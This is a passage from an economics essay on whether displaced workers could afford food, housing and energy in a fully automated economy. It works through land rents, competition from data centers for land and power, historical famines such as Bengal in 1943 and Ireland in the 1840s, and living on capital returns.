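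Even 2.5 meals may be too hopeful, because it assumes that trading costs nothing. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith, argues that the model's simplifying assumptions break down far from the conditions it was made for. Costless trading is one assumption that could fail. A firm that buys the woman's shirts has to tell her what it wants, wait for her to finish and check the stitching. If that costs the firm the equivalent of 3 meals a day, it won't buy shirts worth only 2.5, even though she has a comparative advantage in making them.

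### Hungry people and cheap taxis

One critic argues in a published reply that Barnett's whole picture is incoherent. The critic imagines a writer in the automated future who can't pay for groceries. Magazines now pay him $3 per thousand words, robotaxis have pushed the pay for driving down to pennies an hour, and robot handymen have pushed the pay for odd jobs down to a few dollars. The critic asks who the customers of all these robots are, and why the most advanced technology in history would fail to produce what people need, when that is the purpose of technology.

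Owners, governments and other firms could be the customers in an automated economy, but it is harder to explain why people might be unable to afford food. Services can be cheap while food is expensive if a taxi ride takes mostly machine time and a meal takes land. Suppose a ride costs 5 cents and a day's food costs $3. A person who earns $2 a day can afford 40 rides but not enough to eat.

But the critic has a point about a world where everything gets cheap. If robots can grow and deliver food as cheaply as they drive taxis, $2 a day may be plenty. Barnett's scenario makes sense only if at least one necessity stays expensive relative to what a person's work pays.

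If millions of people have free time and need haircuts, repairs and food, they could work for one another, as people do now. Cheap robots would not necessarily stop them. To buy a haircut from a robot, a person needs money that the robot's owner will accept, and a person with nothing to sell to the machine economy can't earn any. The less people could sell to the machine economy, the less they could afford to buy from it, and the more reason they would have to buy from their neighbors.

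This is the idea behind Restrepo's zone without AGI. His proof compares an AGI economy with an economy that has no compute at all, so it doesn't rule out people as a group ending up worse off than they are now. People today already rely on computers and automated factories, which somebody else usually owns. Thompson and colleagues object that it is unclear whether workers would benefit from moving from today's partial automation to full automation, and they are much less confident than Restrepo in his conclusion about workers.

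### What people would need to supply one another

A community of excluded people would need land for food and housing, along with tools, energy and materials. Labor can't replace all of these. Thompson and colleagues give the example of rare earth minerals, which are used in electronics and which people can't readily produce by working more.

The size of the community matters too. Restrepo's proof assumes constant returns to scale, which means that a small group with the right mix of skills produces as much per person as the whole economy did. A few thousand people could grow vegetables and repair roofs, but they could hardly run a steel mill, a tractor factory and a hospital at once, as several hundred million people might. A small community would have to buy steel, tractors and hospital care from outside, so it would need something to sell.

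Automation might help here. If robots cut the price of a tractor to a tenth of today's, the community would need to sell only a tenth as much to buy one, provided the price of what it sold didn't fall. With cheap solar panels, medicines and tools, people might live better than they do now while earning very little from the machine economy.

People would also need the freedom to trade. Even without robots, a law against selling food without an expensive license could stop a hungry carpenter from trading a table for a neighbor's potatoes. So could a company that owned all the housing and prohibited business on its property.

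### Two villages

Comparing two hypothetical villages of 100 people shows why land matters. Each village's fields yield 500 meals a day, and its people need 300 to survive. The people of one village own their fields, while those in the other pay a landlord rent worth 150 meals a day. Both villages trade whatever is left for clothes, fuel and tools. Then a data-center company starts bidding for the fields in both places.

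| The company's bid for the fields | What the owning village has | What the renting village has |
|---|---|---|
| No bid yet | 500 meals | 350 meals |
| 250 meals a day | 500 meals | 250 meals, which is 50 too few |
| 600 meals a day | 600 meals, if it leases out the fields | No fields and no harvest |

The village that owns its land can ignore the lower bid and live as it did before. If the company offers 600 meals in rent, the villagers can accept, stop farming and buy more food than they used to grow. The rent is counted in meals, so this holds even if the price of food rises.

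In the renting village, the landlord raises the rent to match the company's bid. The tenants work as hard as before and the fields yield as much, but the tenants no longer have enough to eat. An increase of a third, from 150 to 200 meals a day, is enough to use up everything they had to spare, and the rent rises to 250. The landlord and the tenants together still have 500 meals a day. When land is scarce, Restrepo's argument establishes only that this combined total does not fall, not that the tenants keep enough of it to live on.

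People who own fields could still go hungry or lose their land. Suppose the first village spends 120 of its 500 meals on fuel and fertilizer, and data centers bid up energy prices until those costs double. The village would have 260 meals left, 40 fewer than it needs, unless it could farm with less fuel or lease out some land. A tax based on the market value of the fields could force the villagers to sell some of them. Somebody might also take the land, and Barnett does not rule out people losing their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* discusses the claim that, to European settlers in the Americas, the labor of the people already living there was not necessarily worth more than their land. Comparative advantage means a powerful neighbor can gain by trading with the villagers, but it might gain more by taking their land.

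The warehouse worker is in a weaker position than the tenants because she starts without a field. She and her neighbors could look after one another's children and repair one another's homes, but they could get food this way only if a farmer traded with them. A farmer who can get the same services from robots for less has little reason to accept theirs, unless he prefers dealing with people or wants to help. To feed themselves without him, they would have to buy farmland or earn enough from the machine economy to rent it.

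## Would food, land and energy become cheap or too expensive?

The warehouse worker has $740 a month and needs $900. Suppose the $900 covers $250 for groceries, $500 for a room, $100 for heat and power, and $50 for clothing. If those prices fell by $160 in total, she could live on what she has. Robots that can do her job can presumably also pick lettuce, drive trucks and lay bricks, so prices seem likely to fall somewhat. It is harder to say whether they would stay down as the machine economy kept growing.

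### What a grocery bill pays for

Land accounts for little of the price of food in a rich country. *Food Dollar* (2026), from the U.S. Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service, shows where the money goes when Americans buy domestically produced food, including restaurant meals.

| Who received it | Cents of each dollar, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Restaurants and other food services | 38.6 |
| Food processors | 16.1 |
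| Retailers | 13.8 |
| Wholesalers | 6.3 |
| Farming, fishing and forestry, after paying suppliers | 6.7 |
| Farm suppliers | 3.0 |
| Energy, transport, finance and everything else | 15.5 |

Farms received 11.8 cents of the food dollar and 18.5 cents of each dollar spent on groceries, before paying their suppliers. They paid for farmland rent, seed, fuel and wages out of that. Energy companies received part of the amount in the last row. Pay and benefits for workers along the whole chain took 54.1 cents of the food dollar and 47.1 cents of the grocery dollar.

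So if robots did all the work behind the worker's groceries for almost nothing, and competition made sellers pass the saving on to her, her $250 bill would fall by about $118. She would still be $42 short, but a drop of less than a tenth in the rent on her room would cover that.

Housing may be a bigger problem than food. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* points out that feed got cheaper while engines were replacing horses. People still gave up horses because city land for stables and the time needed to look after them became too valuable. Robots could make houses cheaper to build, but rents also depend on what investors could earn elsewhere. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell expects interest rates after full automation to be many times higher than 5 percent. If a small house costs $200,000 to build and investors want 5 percent a year, it has to bring in $10,000 a year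 in rent. If robots can build it for $40,000 but investors can get 30 percent from robot factories, it has to bring in $12,000.

Existing houses may be more likely to stay affordable. Trammell argues that an ordinary house is almost useless to an automated economy and unattractive to the very rich, who might compete for the world's most beautiful beach but won't want the million or so single-family homes around Kansas City. If people no longer need to live near a job, many of those homes could be cheap to rent.

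### Food's shrinking share of income

Historical data seem to support the optimists. *In The Long Run* (Clauson, 2006) reports that Americans spent 23.4 percent of their disposable income on food in 1929 and 9.9 percent in 2005. A more recent series in the USDA Economic Research Service's *Food Prices and Spending* (2026) puts the 2025 figure at 9.7 percent. Households in richer countries also tend to spend a smaller share on food. Food eaten at home takes less than 10 percent of household spending in the United States and Britain and nearly 60 percent in Nigeria.

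But the share of spending that goes to food depends mostly on income. Our World in Data's *Engel's Law* (2023) shows that people in richer countries spend more dollars on food than people in poorer ones, but a smaller share of their spending, because their total spending is so much higher. If a person's wage collapses, that share rises again. The poorest fifth of American households already spend 33 percent of their pre-tax income on food, compared with 12.2 percent for the middle fifth. A doubling of food prices would annoy the middle fifth but would be a disaster for a family that spends 60 percent of its budget on food. That family is also likely to buy food with less processing and restaurant service, so more of the price would depend on land and fuel.

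### One hectare

Duvenaud worries that after a long period of cheap goods, people will have to bid against machines for some basic resource. He told 80,000 Hours that he has no strong opinion about whether it would be land, power or something else. He imagines that he and his family have opted out of the economy and live comfortably on an acre of land. In this scenario, the government or others with influence eventually come to see this as "criminally decadent", because the ground and sunlight that keep 10 or 100 people alive could run millions of virtual beings.

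His example combines a political danger, that a government might seize the family's acre or tax them off it, with the market danger that the renting village faced when its landlord raised the rent.

The market danger comes from the land's opportunity cost, which here is what its owner could earn by using it for computers. One hectare, a square 100 meters on a side, planted with grain at a moderate yield provides the calories that ten people need. Suppose the harvest sells for $1,200 a year and costs $800 to grow, leaving $400 for the landowner. Each of the ten people then pays $120 a year for grain.

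Those ten people together consume about 1.2 kilowatts of food energy. Solar panels on the same hectare could supply an average of about 100 kilowatts of electricity. This assumes 10 watts per square meter, a reasonable figure for a solar farm in a sunny place. Suppose running computers on this electricity brings in enough to pay the landowner $20,000 a year. A farmer who wants the field has to match that, so the harvest must sell for $20,800, and each person's grain costs $2,080 a year. That is an extra $163 a month, enough to cancel the whole fall in prices that rescued the warehouse worker.

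But a company that could pay $20,000 won't if it can get land for less. It only has to outbid the next-best user, and for now there is plenty of land that hardly anyone wants. Trammell notes that the $411,000 price of a median American house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. The rent on the wheat field approaches $20,000 only after panels and computers have filled most of the land that would serve them equally well.

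### How soon land could run short

People use about 4.8 billion of the world's roughly 13 billion hectares of ice-free land to produce food. About a third of that farmland is used for crops and the rest for grazing. The food people eat provides about 1 terawatt (a trillion watts), while the economy uses about 20 terawatts, mostly from fossil fuels. Data centers used roughly 0.05 terawatts on average in 2024, so their power use would have to grow about 20-fold to match the energy people eat.

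Solar farms supplying all 20 terawatts would cover about 0.2 billion hectares, or 4 percent of the land now used for food. The table shows how long the economy could grow before land became scarce. The last row assumes that energy use grows as fast as output and that all the energy comes from solar panels on land.

| | Economy 10 times as large | 50 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years at 3 percent growth | 78 | 132 | 234 |
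| Years at 10 percent growth | 24 | 41 | 72 |
| Years at 30 percent growth | 9 | 15 | 26 |
| Land under solar panels | 2 billion hectares | 10 billion | 200 billion |

The surface of the Earth, oceans included, is 51 billion hectares, so the last column can't happen as described. Energy use would have to grow more slowly than output, as it has in recent decades. If energy use grew half as fast as output, an economy 1,000 times as large would use about 32 times today's energy, and its panels would cover roughly half of the ice-free land. Nuclear power would take far less land. But 1,000 times today's energy use would release heat equal to about a sixth of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs, so the planet would become dangerously hot however the power was made.

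People disagree about when land would become scarce mostly because they disagree about how fast an automated economy would grow. At 3 percent a year, close to the world's recent growth rate, scarcity would first affect people not yet born. At 30 percent, which no large economy has ever sustained, a worker who is 30 today would see it before retiring.

Computing might run short before food, land or energy. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* cites Rock's law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Energy prices haven't changed much over time, so energy can't explain why these factories are so expensive. Computing could therefore stay scarce for a while without leaving people with less food, at least until robots can build the chip factories and the machines inside them.

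### Why natural resources earn so little

The best evidence against an early shortage of natural resources is how little their owners earn. *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size* (Eden and Kuruc, 2024) estimates that fossil fuels, minerals, timber, cropland and pasture together receive less than 5 percent of world income. That share has shown no trend since 1970, even though the population doubled, the stock of machines and buildings grew even faster, and the use of farmland, fresh water and timber grew much less. If resources had been hard to replace, their owners' share of income should have risen.

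A steady resource share can still mean much higher rents, because it is a share of a growing total. If resources still earn 5 percent when the economy is 50 times as large, their owners receive 50 times as much for the same resources. If farmland kept pace with other resources, rent on the wheat field would rise from $400 to $20,000. This would matter little to people whose incomes had also grown 50-fold, but it would matter to someone living on $740 a month. In the past, farmers have softened this effect by growing more on each hectare, and grain yields have roughly tripled since the early 1960s.

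The share itself could rise if resources turned out to be harder to replace than they have been so far. Eden and Kuruc work out what it would take to lift it from about 3 percent to 30. In their formula, when labor and capital grow n-fold relative to resources, the ratio of resource income to all other income is multiplied by

n^((1−σ)/σ)

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between resources and everything else. At σ = 1, its value in Barnett's formula, the share never changes, and this case fits the data since 1970. Going from 3 to 30 percent means multiplying the ratio by about 14. If labor and capital merely double relative to resources, σ would have to be 0.21 or less, which Eden and Kuruc consider far from anything the historical record supports.

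Their formula is less reassuring for a much larger economy. A σ of 0.47 is low enough if labor and capital grow tenfold, and a σ of 0.72 is low enough if they grow 1,000-fold. It would be easy to miss a σ of 0.72 in fifty years of data. If labor and capital had grown 2.5-fold relative to resources, the share would have risen from 3 percent to only about 4.2 percent, and swings in the price of oil could hide a change that small. Eden and Kuruc study human populations near today's size and say they have little confidence in statements about much larger ones. A billion AI workers would be well outside the range they had in mind.

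Trammell takes the 5 percent figure from their paper and similarly distinguishes the near future from the distant future. The share may stay low for a long time, but would presumably approach 100 percent if people filled the world with solar panels and robot factories. The figure leaves out urban land, which is valuable mainly because other people are nearby.

The speed of growth also matters. Eden and Kuruc cite research on fossil fuels which found that a resource can be very hard to replace in the short run, yet its share of income can stay steady in the long run because inventors find ways to use less of it. At 30 percent annual growth, the economy doubles about every two and a half years. AI researchers might find substitutes much faster than people did, but installing them would still take time, and families would need to eat in the meantime.

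### Food and electricity prices so far

Nothing in American food prices suggests that people are competing with machines for farmland. According to the USDA Economic Research Service, grocery prices rose 2.3 percent in 2025, less than the 20-year average of 2.6 percent. Egg prices rose 21.9 percent, but that was because of bird flu.

Data centers already appear to be making electricity more expensive in some places. PJM, which runs the power grid for 13 states and Washington, D.C., uses auctions to set what it pays power plants to be available when needed. The price for the year starting in June 2025 was about nine times the previous year's, and the grid's independent monitor named data centers as a main cause. Households pay for this capacity through their electricity bills, but it is only one part of the bill. Companies can also build more power plants, which could bring the price down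 again, so we can learn little from this shortage about a world short of sunlight or land. It looks more like the early shortage Barnett describes, in which AI grows faster than the equipment that supports it.

### Synthetic food and resources beyond Earth

Crops are very inefficient at turning sunlight into food. Suppose factories could use electricity to make edible calories, perhaps by feeding microbes, and a tenth of the energy ended up in the food. The hectare of solar panels would then feed about 80 people instead of ten. At a rent of $20,000, each person's share of the land would cost $250 a year instead of $2,000. Each person's food would take about 10,500 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, which would cost $44 a month at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. That might work well for the warehouse worker, but she would have to compete with data centers for the electricity.

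If rents rise as fast as the economy grows, they cancel an eightfold improvement after about 70 years at 3 percent growth and after eight years at 30 percent.

Space has far more room and sunlight than the Earth, which receives only about one part in two billion of the sun's light. Trammell thinks that new technology may let large amounts of capital operate in space or in international waters. This could protect people who stay on Earth. No company would pay more for a field than it costs to do the same computing in orbit, so cheap spaceflight would cap rents. Nobody can predict whether launch and construction costs would be low enough for that cap to keep bread affordable. In an essay for Epoch AI, Barnett includes land throughout the solar system and still treats land as something that could run short. At 30 percent growth, an economy would expand two-billionfold in about 82 years, though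 it would probably run into other limits long before that.

### Who gets the higher rent

When land becomes expensive, its owners receive the higher rent. If each of the ten people who eat from the hectare owned a tenth of it, each would receive an extra $1,960 a year, exactly enough to cover the increase in the price of their grain. The world has about a fifth of a hectare of cropland per person, twice what this diet requires, so if everyone owned an equal share, expensive land would not make anyone go hungry.

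Ownership is nowhere near that equal. Even homeowners may own little that would rise in value. For the poorer half of Americans, homes make up about half of all wealth, according to Trammell, but most of a typical home's value lies in the building and in being close to other people. A homeowner also can't lease out the land under the house she lives in. The warehouse worker rents her room and owns no land, so the whole increase would come out of her $740 unless a government taxed land and shared the proceeds, or reserved some fields for growing food.

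## Have people starved before because their work lost its value?

People have often starved in places where others could still buy food, because nothing they had to sell would pay for it. The economist Amartya Sen built a theory of famine around such cases. *Poverty and Famines* (Sen, 1981) starts from the point that starvation means some people don't have enough to eat, which can happen even when there is enough food for everyone.

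### What a person can obtain

Sen uses the word entitlement for the set of goods a person can obtain legally. A woman might grow food, buy it with wages or savings, or receive it from the state or from relatives. She can use or trade what she owns, including her ability to work, to get various combinations of goods, after taxes and benefits. She faces starvation if none of the combinations she could get contains enough food. Korinek and Juelfs's condition, T + w < c₀, is a simple version of this for a person who buys everything with money.

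For someone who lives by selling one thing, Sen reduces the idea to a formula:

food she can buy = q × p / p_f

Here q is the amount she sells, p is its price and p_f is the price of food. A laborer sells days of work, so she could go hungry if she finds fewer of them, if each day pays less, or if food costs more. A food shortage hurts her by raising p_f, but p_f can also rise when other people get richer and buy more food.

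Two equally poor people may face very different risks. Sen compares a sharecropper, who keeps part of the rice he grows, with a farm laborer who earns a fixed money wage. In normal times the laborer may be more secure, since a bad harvest doesn't cut his wage. But if the price of rice quadruples, the sharecropper can still eat his share, while the laborer's wage buys only a quarter as much rice.

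### Bengal in 1943

Sen's main example is Bengal, then a province of British India. Japan had conquered neighboring Burma in 1942, and the British were spending heavily on military construction in Bengal, paid for partly by printing money. In December 1942, rice sold wholesale in Calcutta for 13 to 14 rupees per maund (about 82 pounds). By March 1943 it cost 21 rupees, and by August 37.

Sen took the daily pay of unskilled male laborers from the log books of a farm and a dairy in Birbhum district. The table compares that pay with the local price of rice, counting a seer as two pounds.

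| | Day's wage, rupees | Rice, rupees per seer | Rice a day's wage could buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1941 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 5.3 pounds |
| November 1942 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 2.0 pounds |
| January 1943 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 3.7 pounds |
| May 1943 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 1.3 pounds |
| August 1943 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 1.7 pounds |
| December 1943 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 4.2 pounds |

An adult living on rice needs about a pound a day to survive. In May 1943, a laborer could earn enough to feed himself and almost nobody else, and only on days when he found work. His money wage was a third higher than in December 1941, but rice cost more than five times as much.

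Barbers fared even worse. By the summer of 1943, the price of a haircut bought less than a fifth of the rice it had bought in December 1941. Hungry villagers also cut back on fish, milk and crafts, so the people who sold them lost customers just as rice became expensive. Many fishermen had already lost their boats, because the authorities had removed any boat that could carry more than ten people so that the Japanese could not take it.

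Sen's closest evidence on deaths by occupation comes from two surveys; he gives no count for the whole province. One survey covered a fifth of the families in 386 villages and recorded how many became destitute between January 1943 and May 1944. The other covered five villages in the badly affected Faridpur district and also recorded how many families the famine wiped out.

| Occupation | Became destitute, 386 villages | Became destitute, Faridpur | Wiped out, Faridpur |
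|---|---|---|---|
| Farm laborers | 4.6% | 52% | 40% |
| Craftspeople | 3.8% | 35% | 10% |
| Peasant farmers and sharecroppers | 1.3% | 18% | 6% |
| Fishing families | 9.6% | not given | not given |

The larger survey probably understates the damage, since its interviewers could question only survivors. But in both surveys, people who grew rice did much better than people who worked for wages, as Sen's approach predicts.

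An official inquiry estimated about 1.5 million deaths. Sen estimates about 3 million, partly because he counts deaths from the epidemics that continued until 1946. The death rate peaked in December 1943, when farmers were bringing in the largest harvest Bengal had ever had. Starvation had mostly ended by then, but malaria, cholera and other diseases were spreading among people whom hunger had weakened or driven from their homes.

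Calcutta's workers were much safer. While people from the countryside died in the city's streets, employers and the government guaranteed food to more than a million workers and dependents because the city's factories were important to the war.

Sen calls this a "boom famine". Bengal's economy was expanding, and people with jobs in the army, construction and war industries could pay more for rice, which put it out of reach of people whose pay had not kept up. The work of farm laborers and barbers bought less rice because others could outbid them, not because machines had replaced them. Duvenaud describes a similar late danger, in which people can't match what the machine economy will pay for land or energy.

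### How short was the rice?

If Bengal had enough rice in 1943, its famine shows that people can starve amid adequate food. Sen found that the winter crop of 1942, by far the most important of the year, was 17 percent below the average of the previous four years. But with other harvests and imports included, the total rice supply for 1943 was only about 5 percent below the average of the previous five years, and 13 percent higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. After he included wheat and allowed for population growth, supply per person was still about 9 percent higher than in 1941.

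Even a 5 percent food shortfall can be deadly if most people don't eat less. Suppose 100 people need 100 rations and the supply falls to 95. If 80 of them can afford to keep eating as before, the other 20 must share 15 rations. If the 80 also buy five extra rations because they fear running out, the others have only 10, half of what they need.

The economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda thinks the shortage was more serious than Sen allows. In *‘Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency’* (2010), he calculates that Bengal's normal harvest provided at most a pound of rice (under 2,000 calories) a day for each adult man or the equivalent, so the province had little to spare even in a good year.

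Ó Gráda also doubts that speculators were holding back large amounts of rice. Officials searched the countryside in June 1943, and 2,850 officers searched about 250,000 homes and businesses in Calcutta and neighboring Howrah in August. The rural searches found a little over 300,000 tons, about 3 percent of a year's supply, and the provincial government admitted that hardly any of it was surplus. In July the authorities brought 622 prosecutions for hoarding and profiteering, but only 43 involved rice. Ó Gráda argues that if traders had been holding huge stocks, prices should have fallen further when the traders sold them after the next harvest.

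Another dispute concerns brown spot, a fungal disease of rice. In letters to the New York Review of Books in 2011, the historian Mark Tauger cited an Indian rice scientist's finding that the strain that struck in late 1942 was unusually virulent and that no common variety of rice could resist it. Sen replied that the crop data came from only two research stations and that weather affects regions differently. Tauger answered that the weather had been unusually uniform that year and had helped the disease spread all over Bengal.

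Peter Bowbrick, a hostile critic of Sen, questions whether enough people had the money to bid up the price. According to *Professor Sen's explanations examined*, people normally spent perhaps 90 percent of their income on food, and employers gave industrial workers food instead of raising their wages to match prices.

Sen had anticipated some of these objections. He corrected the official crop figures and deliberately chose a high rate of population growth, which made supply per person look worse. He also addressed the argument that stocks from earlier years had run out, replying that nobody had measured those stocks and that average supply over 1942 and 1943 was higher than in any other two-year period he examined. But all these calculations start from crop estimates that even officials considered unreliable. If the estimates missed much of the damage from brown spot, Bengal had less rice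 than Sen thought.

The searches are good evidence that hoarding was not the main cause of the famine, although some villagers may have hidden their rice. It is harder to say whether the harvest was bad enough to cause a famine by itself. The occupational figures can't settle this, because a real shortage would also have raised prices and hurt wage earners most. They do show that the shortage, whatever its size, mostly hurt people who had to buy their rice.

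More food was available outside Bengal. Other Indian provinces were supposed to send 370,000 tons of rice over a year but sent 44,000 in the first seven months. In July 1943, the war cabinet in London rejected a plea for large shipments and offered 50,000 tons of Australian wheat, to be held in Ceylon, and 100,000 tons of Iraqi barley. Leo Amery, the minister responsible for India, wrote in his diary that Churchill might be right that starving Bengalis mattered less to the war than starving Greeks. Ó Gráda concluded, in a passage quoted in *The Causes of Bengal Famine* (2015), that the main cause was a lack of political will to divert food from the war effort. Sen also blames the government for failing to import more food, and says that breaking a famine takes a large public supply of food, however the famine began.

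Ethiopia in 1973 may be a better example of hunger without a national shortage. A government survey of the 1972 harvest rated production as normal or better in 79 percent of districts. But in the province of Wollo, farmers and herders had lost their crops and animals to drought and had nothing to exchange for food from elsewhere. Some food even left Wollo during the famine.

### Ireland in the 1840s

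The same thing happened in Ireland on a larger scale. A disease struck the potato crop in 1845 and destroyed most of the next year's crop. About a million of Ireland's roughly 8.5 million people died of hunger and disease, while merchants continued to ship grain and livestock to England. Sen finds this unsurprising because merchants send food to people who can pay for it, and starving Irish families had no money to buy it.

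But Sen's account only partly fits Ireland, because the loss of food was enormous. Roughly a third of the population depended on potatoes for most of their diet, and the exported grain could have replaced only part of what they lost. In 1847, Ireland imported several times as much grain as it exported. Stopping exports would have helped most in the winter of 1846–47, before most of the imports arrived.

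The potato failure also destroyed the value of many people's work. Farm laborers were often paid with a small plot for growing potatoes instead of money. When the crop rotted, they had worked for nothing, and few had savings to buy grain. The government offered jobs on public works, but the pay often couldn't cover a family's food at famine prices.

In the summer of 1847, the government's soup kitchens gave free food to about three million people a day at their peak, and deaths fell. The government then closed the kitchens, left the cost of relief mainly to Irish property taxpayers, and refused aid to families holding more than a quarter of an acre, so many had to choose between keeping their land and eating. Deaths from hunger and disease remained high for several more years. The soup kitchens had shown that the state could feed a large part of the population at short notice, so a lack of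 food can't fully explain the later deaths.

### Britain's handloom weavers

The handloom weavers are a closer parallel to automation, because machines took over their trade during peacetime growth. By historical estimates, cotton weavers earned an average of about 20 shillings a week in 1806, 8 in 1820 and 6 in 1830. Prices fell too, but by much less. Britain had about 240,000 cotton handloom weavers in the 1820s and around 43,000 by 1850.

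Weavers' pay fell partly because so many people entered the trade. Weaving plain cloth was easy to learn, and migrants and soldiers returning from the Napoleonic Wars crowded in. Most of the fall in pay came before 1820, when Britain still had only about 14,000 power looms. Power looms then spread rapidly and kept pay from recovering. In Korinek and Suh's model, displaced workers similarly crowd into the tasks that machines can't yet do.

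Many weavers went hungry, and poor diets probably shortened many lives, but no famine on the scale of Ireland's or Bengal's followed. One reason was the English Poor Law, which required each parish to support its destitute residents from a tax on property. Some parishes in the textile districts topped up the earnings of weavers with large families. An 1834 reform was meant to require people who were fit to work to enter a workhouse to get help, but northern towns resisted it and often kept giving aid to people at home. Scottish law gave unemployed people who were fit to work no right to parish support. When trade collapsed in the weaving town of Paisley in the early 1840s, thousands depended on charity.

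Poor relief was not the weavers' only support. Their children could earn wages in the factories that were ruining their parents, and younger weavers could move to other work. The weavers' history is encouraging about the early danger, because even stingy relief helped keep most of them alive in a country far poorer than any rich country today. It is less encouraging about full automation, because the children of displaced workers would have no factory jobs to take.

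### The fall in the number of horses

Leontief's comparison of workers to horses describes what can happen when no other job turns up. The number of horses and mules on American farms fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 3 million in 1960. A horse has to eat whether or not it works, and once tractors could do the same work for less than the cost of feed and care, most farmers had no reason to keep horses. The horses had become economically redundant in Korinek and Juelfs's sense.

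Starvation was not the main cause of the decline in horses. A working horse might live about 20 years, so farmers had to replace roughly 5 percent of their horses every year to keep the number steady. Between 1915 and 1960, the number fell by slightly less than 5 percent a year on average. Farmers could have caused the whole decline by breeding fewer foals, although they also sent many horses to slaughter.

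Workers differ from horses in that their employers don't decide how many of them are born or whether they go on living after they stop being useful. Unlike horses, many people also own property and can vote.

But these differences protect only people who have property and political power, so the comparison with horses is least misleading for people who have neither. Most of Bengal's farm laborers had no land. The province had an elected government, but most adults could not vote, and the cabinet that controlled the ships was in London.

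### Do democracies prevent famine?

Sen later argued that famines do not happen in functioning democracies. A famine can kill many people while barely affecting the ministers who could stop it. A free press makes it harder for them to deny the problem, and elections give them a reason to act. His best-known comparison is between India, which has had no famine on Bengal's scale since independence, and China, where a famine killed tens of millions of people between 1959 and 1961 while the government suppressed bad news.

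Ó Gráda cites research by Besley and Burgess, who found that Indian state governments provided more generous disaster relief where more people read newspapers and elections were more competitive. Research by Banik supports this finding. These studies support Sen's explanation of why democracies respond to famine, but they measure relief within one democracy, so they can't show that democracies never have famines.

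Bengal's press had a mixed record. Wartime censors held back news, including the scale of a cyclone that had damaged crops in October 1942. *The Statesman*, Calcutta's leading English-language newspaper, spent months repeating official claims about hoarding. It became more critical in July 1943 and published photographs of starving people in August. Officials began relief in Calcutta that month, but by then people had been dying for weeks. Ó Gráda suggests that Sen's argument may need to be qualified for democracies at war.

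Hunger has killed people under other elected governments. Ireland sent members to the British Parliament throughout its famine, although few Irishmen could vote. Sudan had an elected government in 1988, when famine killed very large numbers of people in the war-torn south. People also died of hunger during severe food crises under elected governments in Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, though far fewer than in Bengal.

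Defenders of Sen can fairly say that democracy was not functioning properly in Ireland, where most of the hungry had no vote, or in southern Sudan, where civil war cut many people off from the government. But if every famine counts as proof that a democracy was not functioning, Sen's claim can't be tested. Many democracies are also rich, which makes relief easier to afford. There is good support for a weaker claim, that elections and a free press make mass starvation much less likely. That claim doesn't cover ordinary malnutrition, which has persisted in democratic India and rarely makes headlines, and we can't infer from it whether democracy would survive full automation.

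### Why relief matters more than average wealth

According to Sen, rich countries avoid famine because of social security, not because their people are rich on average. He argued, at a time of high unemployment in Britain and the United States, that both countries would have widespread starvation without benefits. He didn't test this, and savings, relatives and charities would have fed some of the unemployed. But if he is broadly right, preventing famine in an automated economy would require more of the social security that rich countries already provide.

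Relief has often failed because it came too late or went to the wrong place. Sen quotes figures showing that Ethiopia's government had distributed only 12,000 tonnes of grain by November 1973, when the worst of the famine in the north was over. Foreign donors sent another 126,000 tonnes over the next 13 months. About 70 percent of that aid went to the two northern provinces, where the emergency had nearly ended, and 8 percent went to Harerghe, where the famine was then at its height.

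Sending food is not always enough. If merchants had brought more rice to Birbhum in May 1943, a day's pay would still have bought a laborer only 1.3 pounds unless the extra supply lowered the price. He needed free food, cheaper food or more money. Reliable help in 1943 went mostly to workers in Calcutta whom the government needed for the war, and a farm laborer had no comparable claim to it.

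## Could people live on what they own?

A household that owns enough land, shares or machinery doesn't need a wage. The warehouse worker earns $40 a month from her savings, which would total $9,600 at a return of 5 percent a year. She couldn't live on $40 a month if she lost her wage. But full automation might also raise the return on savings, and then she would need much less capital to live on.

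### The price of doing without a wage

The table shows what she would need at three rates of return if her wage fell to zero and her necessities still cost $900 a month. A person who owns her home outright saves the $500 for a room, before repairs and property tax.

| Return per year | Capital a renter needs | Capital a homeowner needs | Monthly income from $9,600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | $216,000 | $96,000 | $40 |
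| 20 percent | $54,000 | $24,000 | $160 |
| 50 percent | $21,600 | $9,600 | $400 |

An interest rate of 50 percent is far above what savings accounts pay today, but it would fit Trammell's forecast of very high rates once machines can build more machines without needing workers. At 50 percent, a homeowner with the same savings as the warehouse worker could live on the interest.

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, the AI researcher Beren (2024) describes a hopeful argument he hears fairly often, that people would become rentiers and live well because they own the machine economy. They might not even need to be good investors. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarizes an argument that everyone would have about equally good AI advisers, so everyone's capital would grow at the same rate. The rich would stay far ahead, but other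 people would not need to keep up with them to afford food.

High returns help much less if a person has to start spending her capital right away. With no wage, the worker's $9,600 would last about 11 months at 5 percent and about 14 months at 50 percent. If she could live on her wage for two years while her savings earned 50 percent, they would grow to $21,600 and she could live on the returns indefinitely. At 20 percent, she would have to wait more than nine years to reach the $54,000 she would need at that rate. She may not have that long, because the same change that made returns soar would also make her wage collapse.

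She also has to keep up with prices. If her cost of living rises at a rate g each year and her capital earns r, she must reinvest part of what she earns, and the capital she needs at the start is

K = c₀ / (r − g)

where c₀ is now a year's subsistence, or $10,800. At a return of 50 percent, with the cost of living rising 30 percent a year, she needs $54,000 instead of $21,600. If her costs rise as fast as her capital grows, no sum will last forever.

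When high returns let someone live on little capital, a loss can also ruin them faster. Suppose she has exactly $21,600 earning 50 percent, pays for each year's necessities at the end of the year, and loses $2,000 to a scam. Her next return is $1,000 too small, so she has to spend some of her capital, and the shortfall grows by half every year. She runs out of money in the sixth year. If she had $216,000 earning 5 percent, she could lose the same amount and not run out for more than 90 years.

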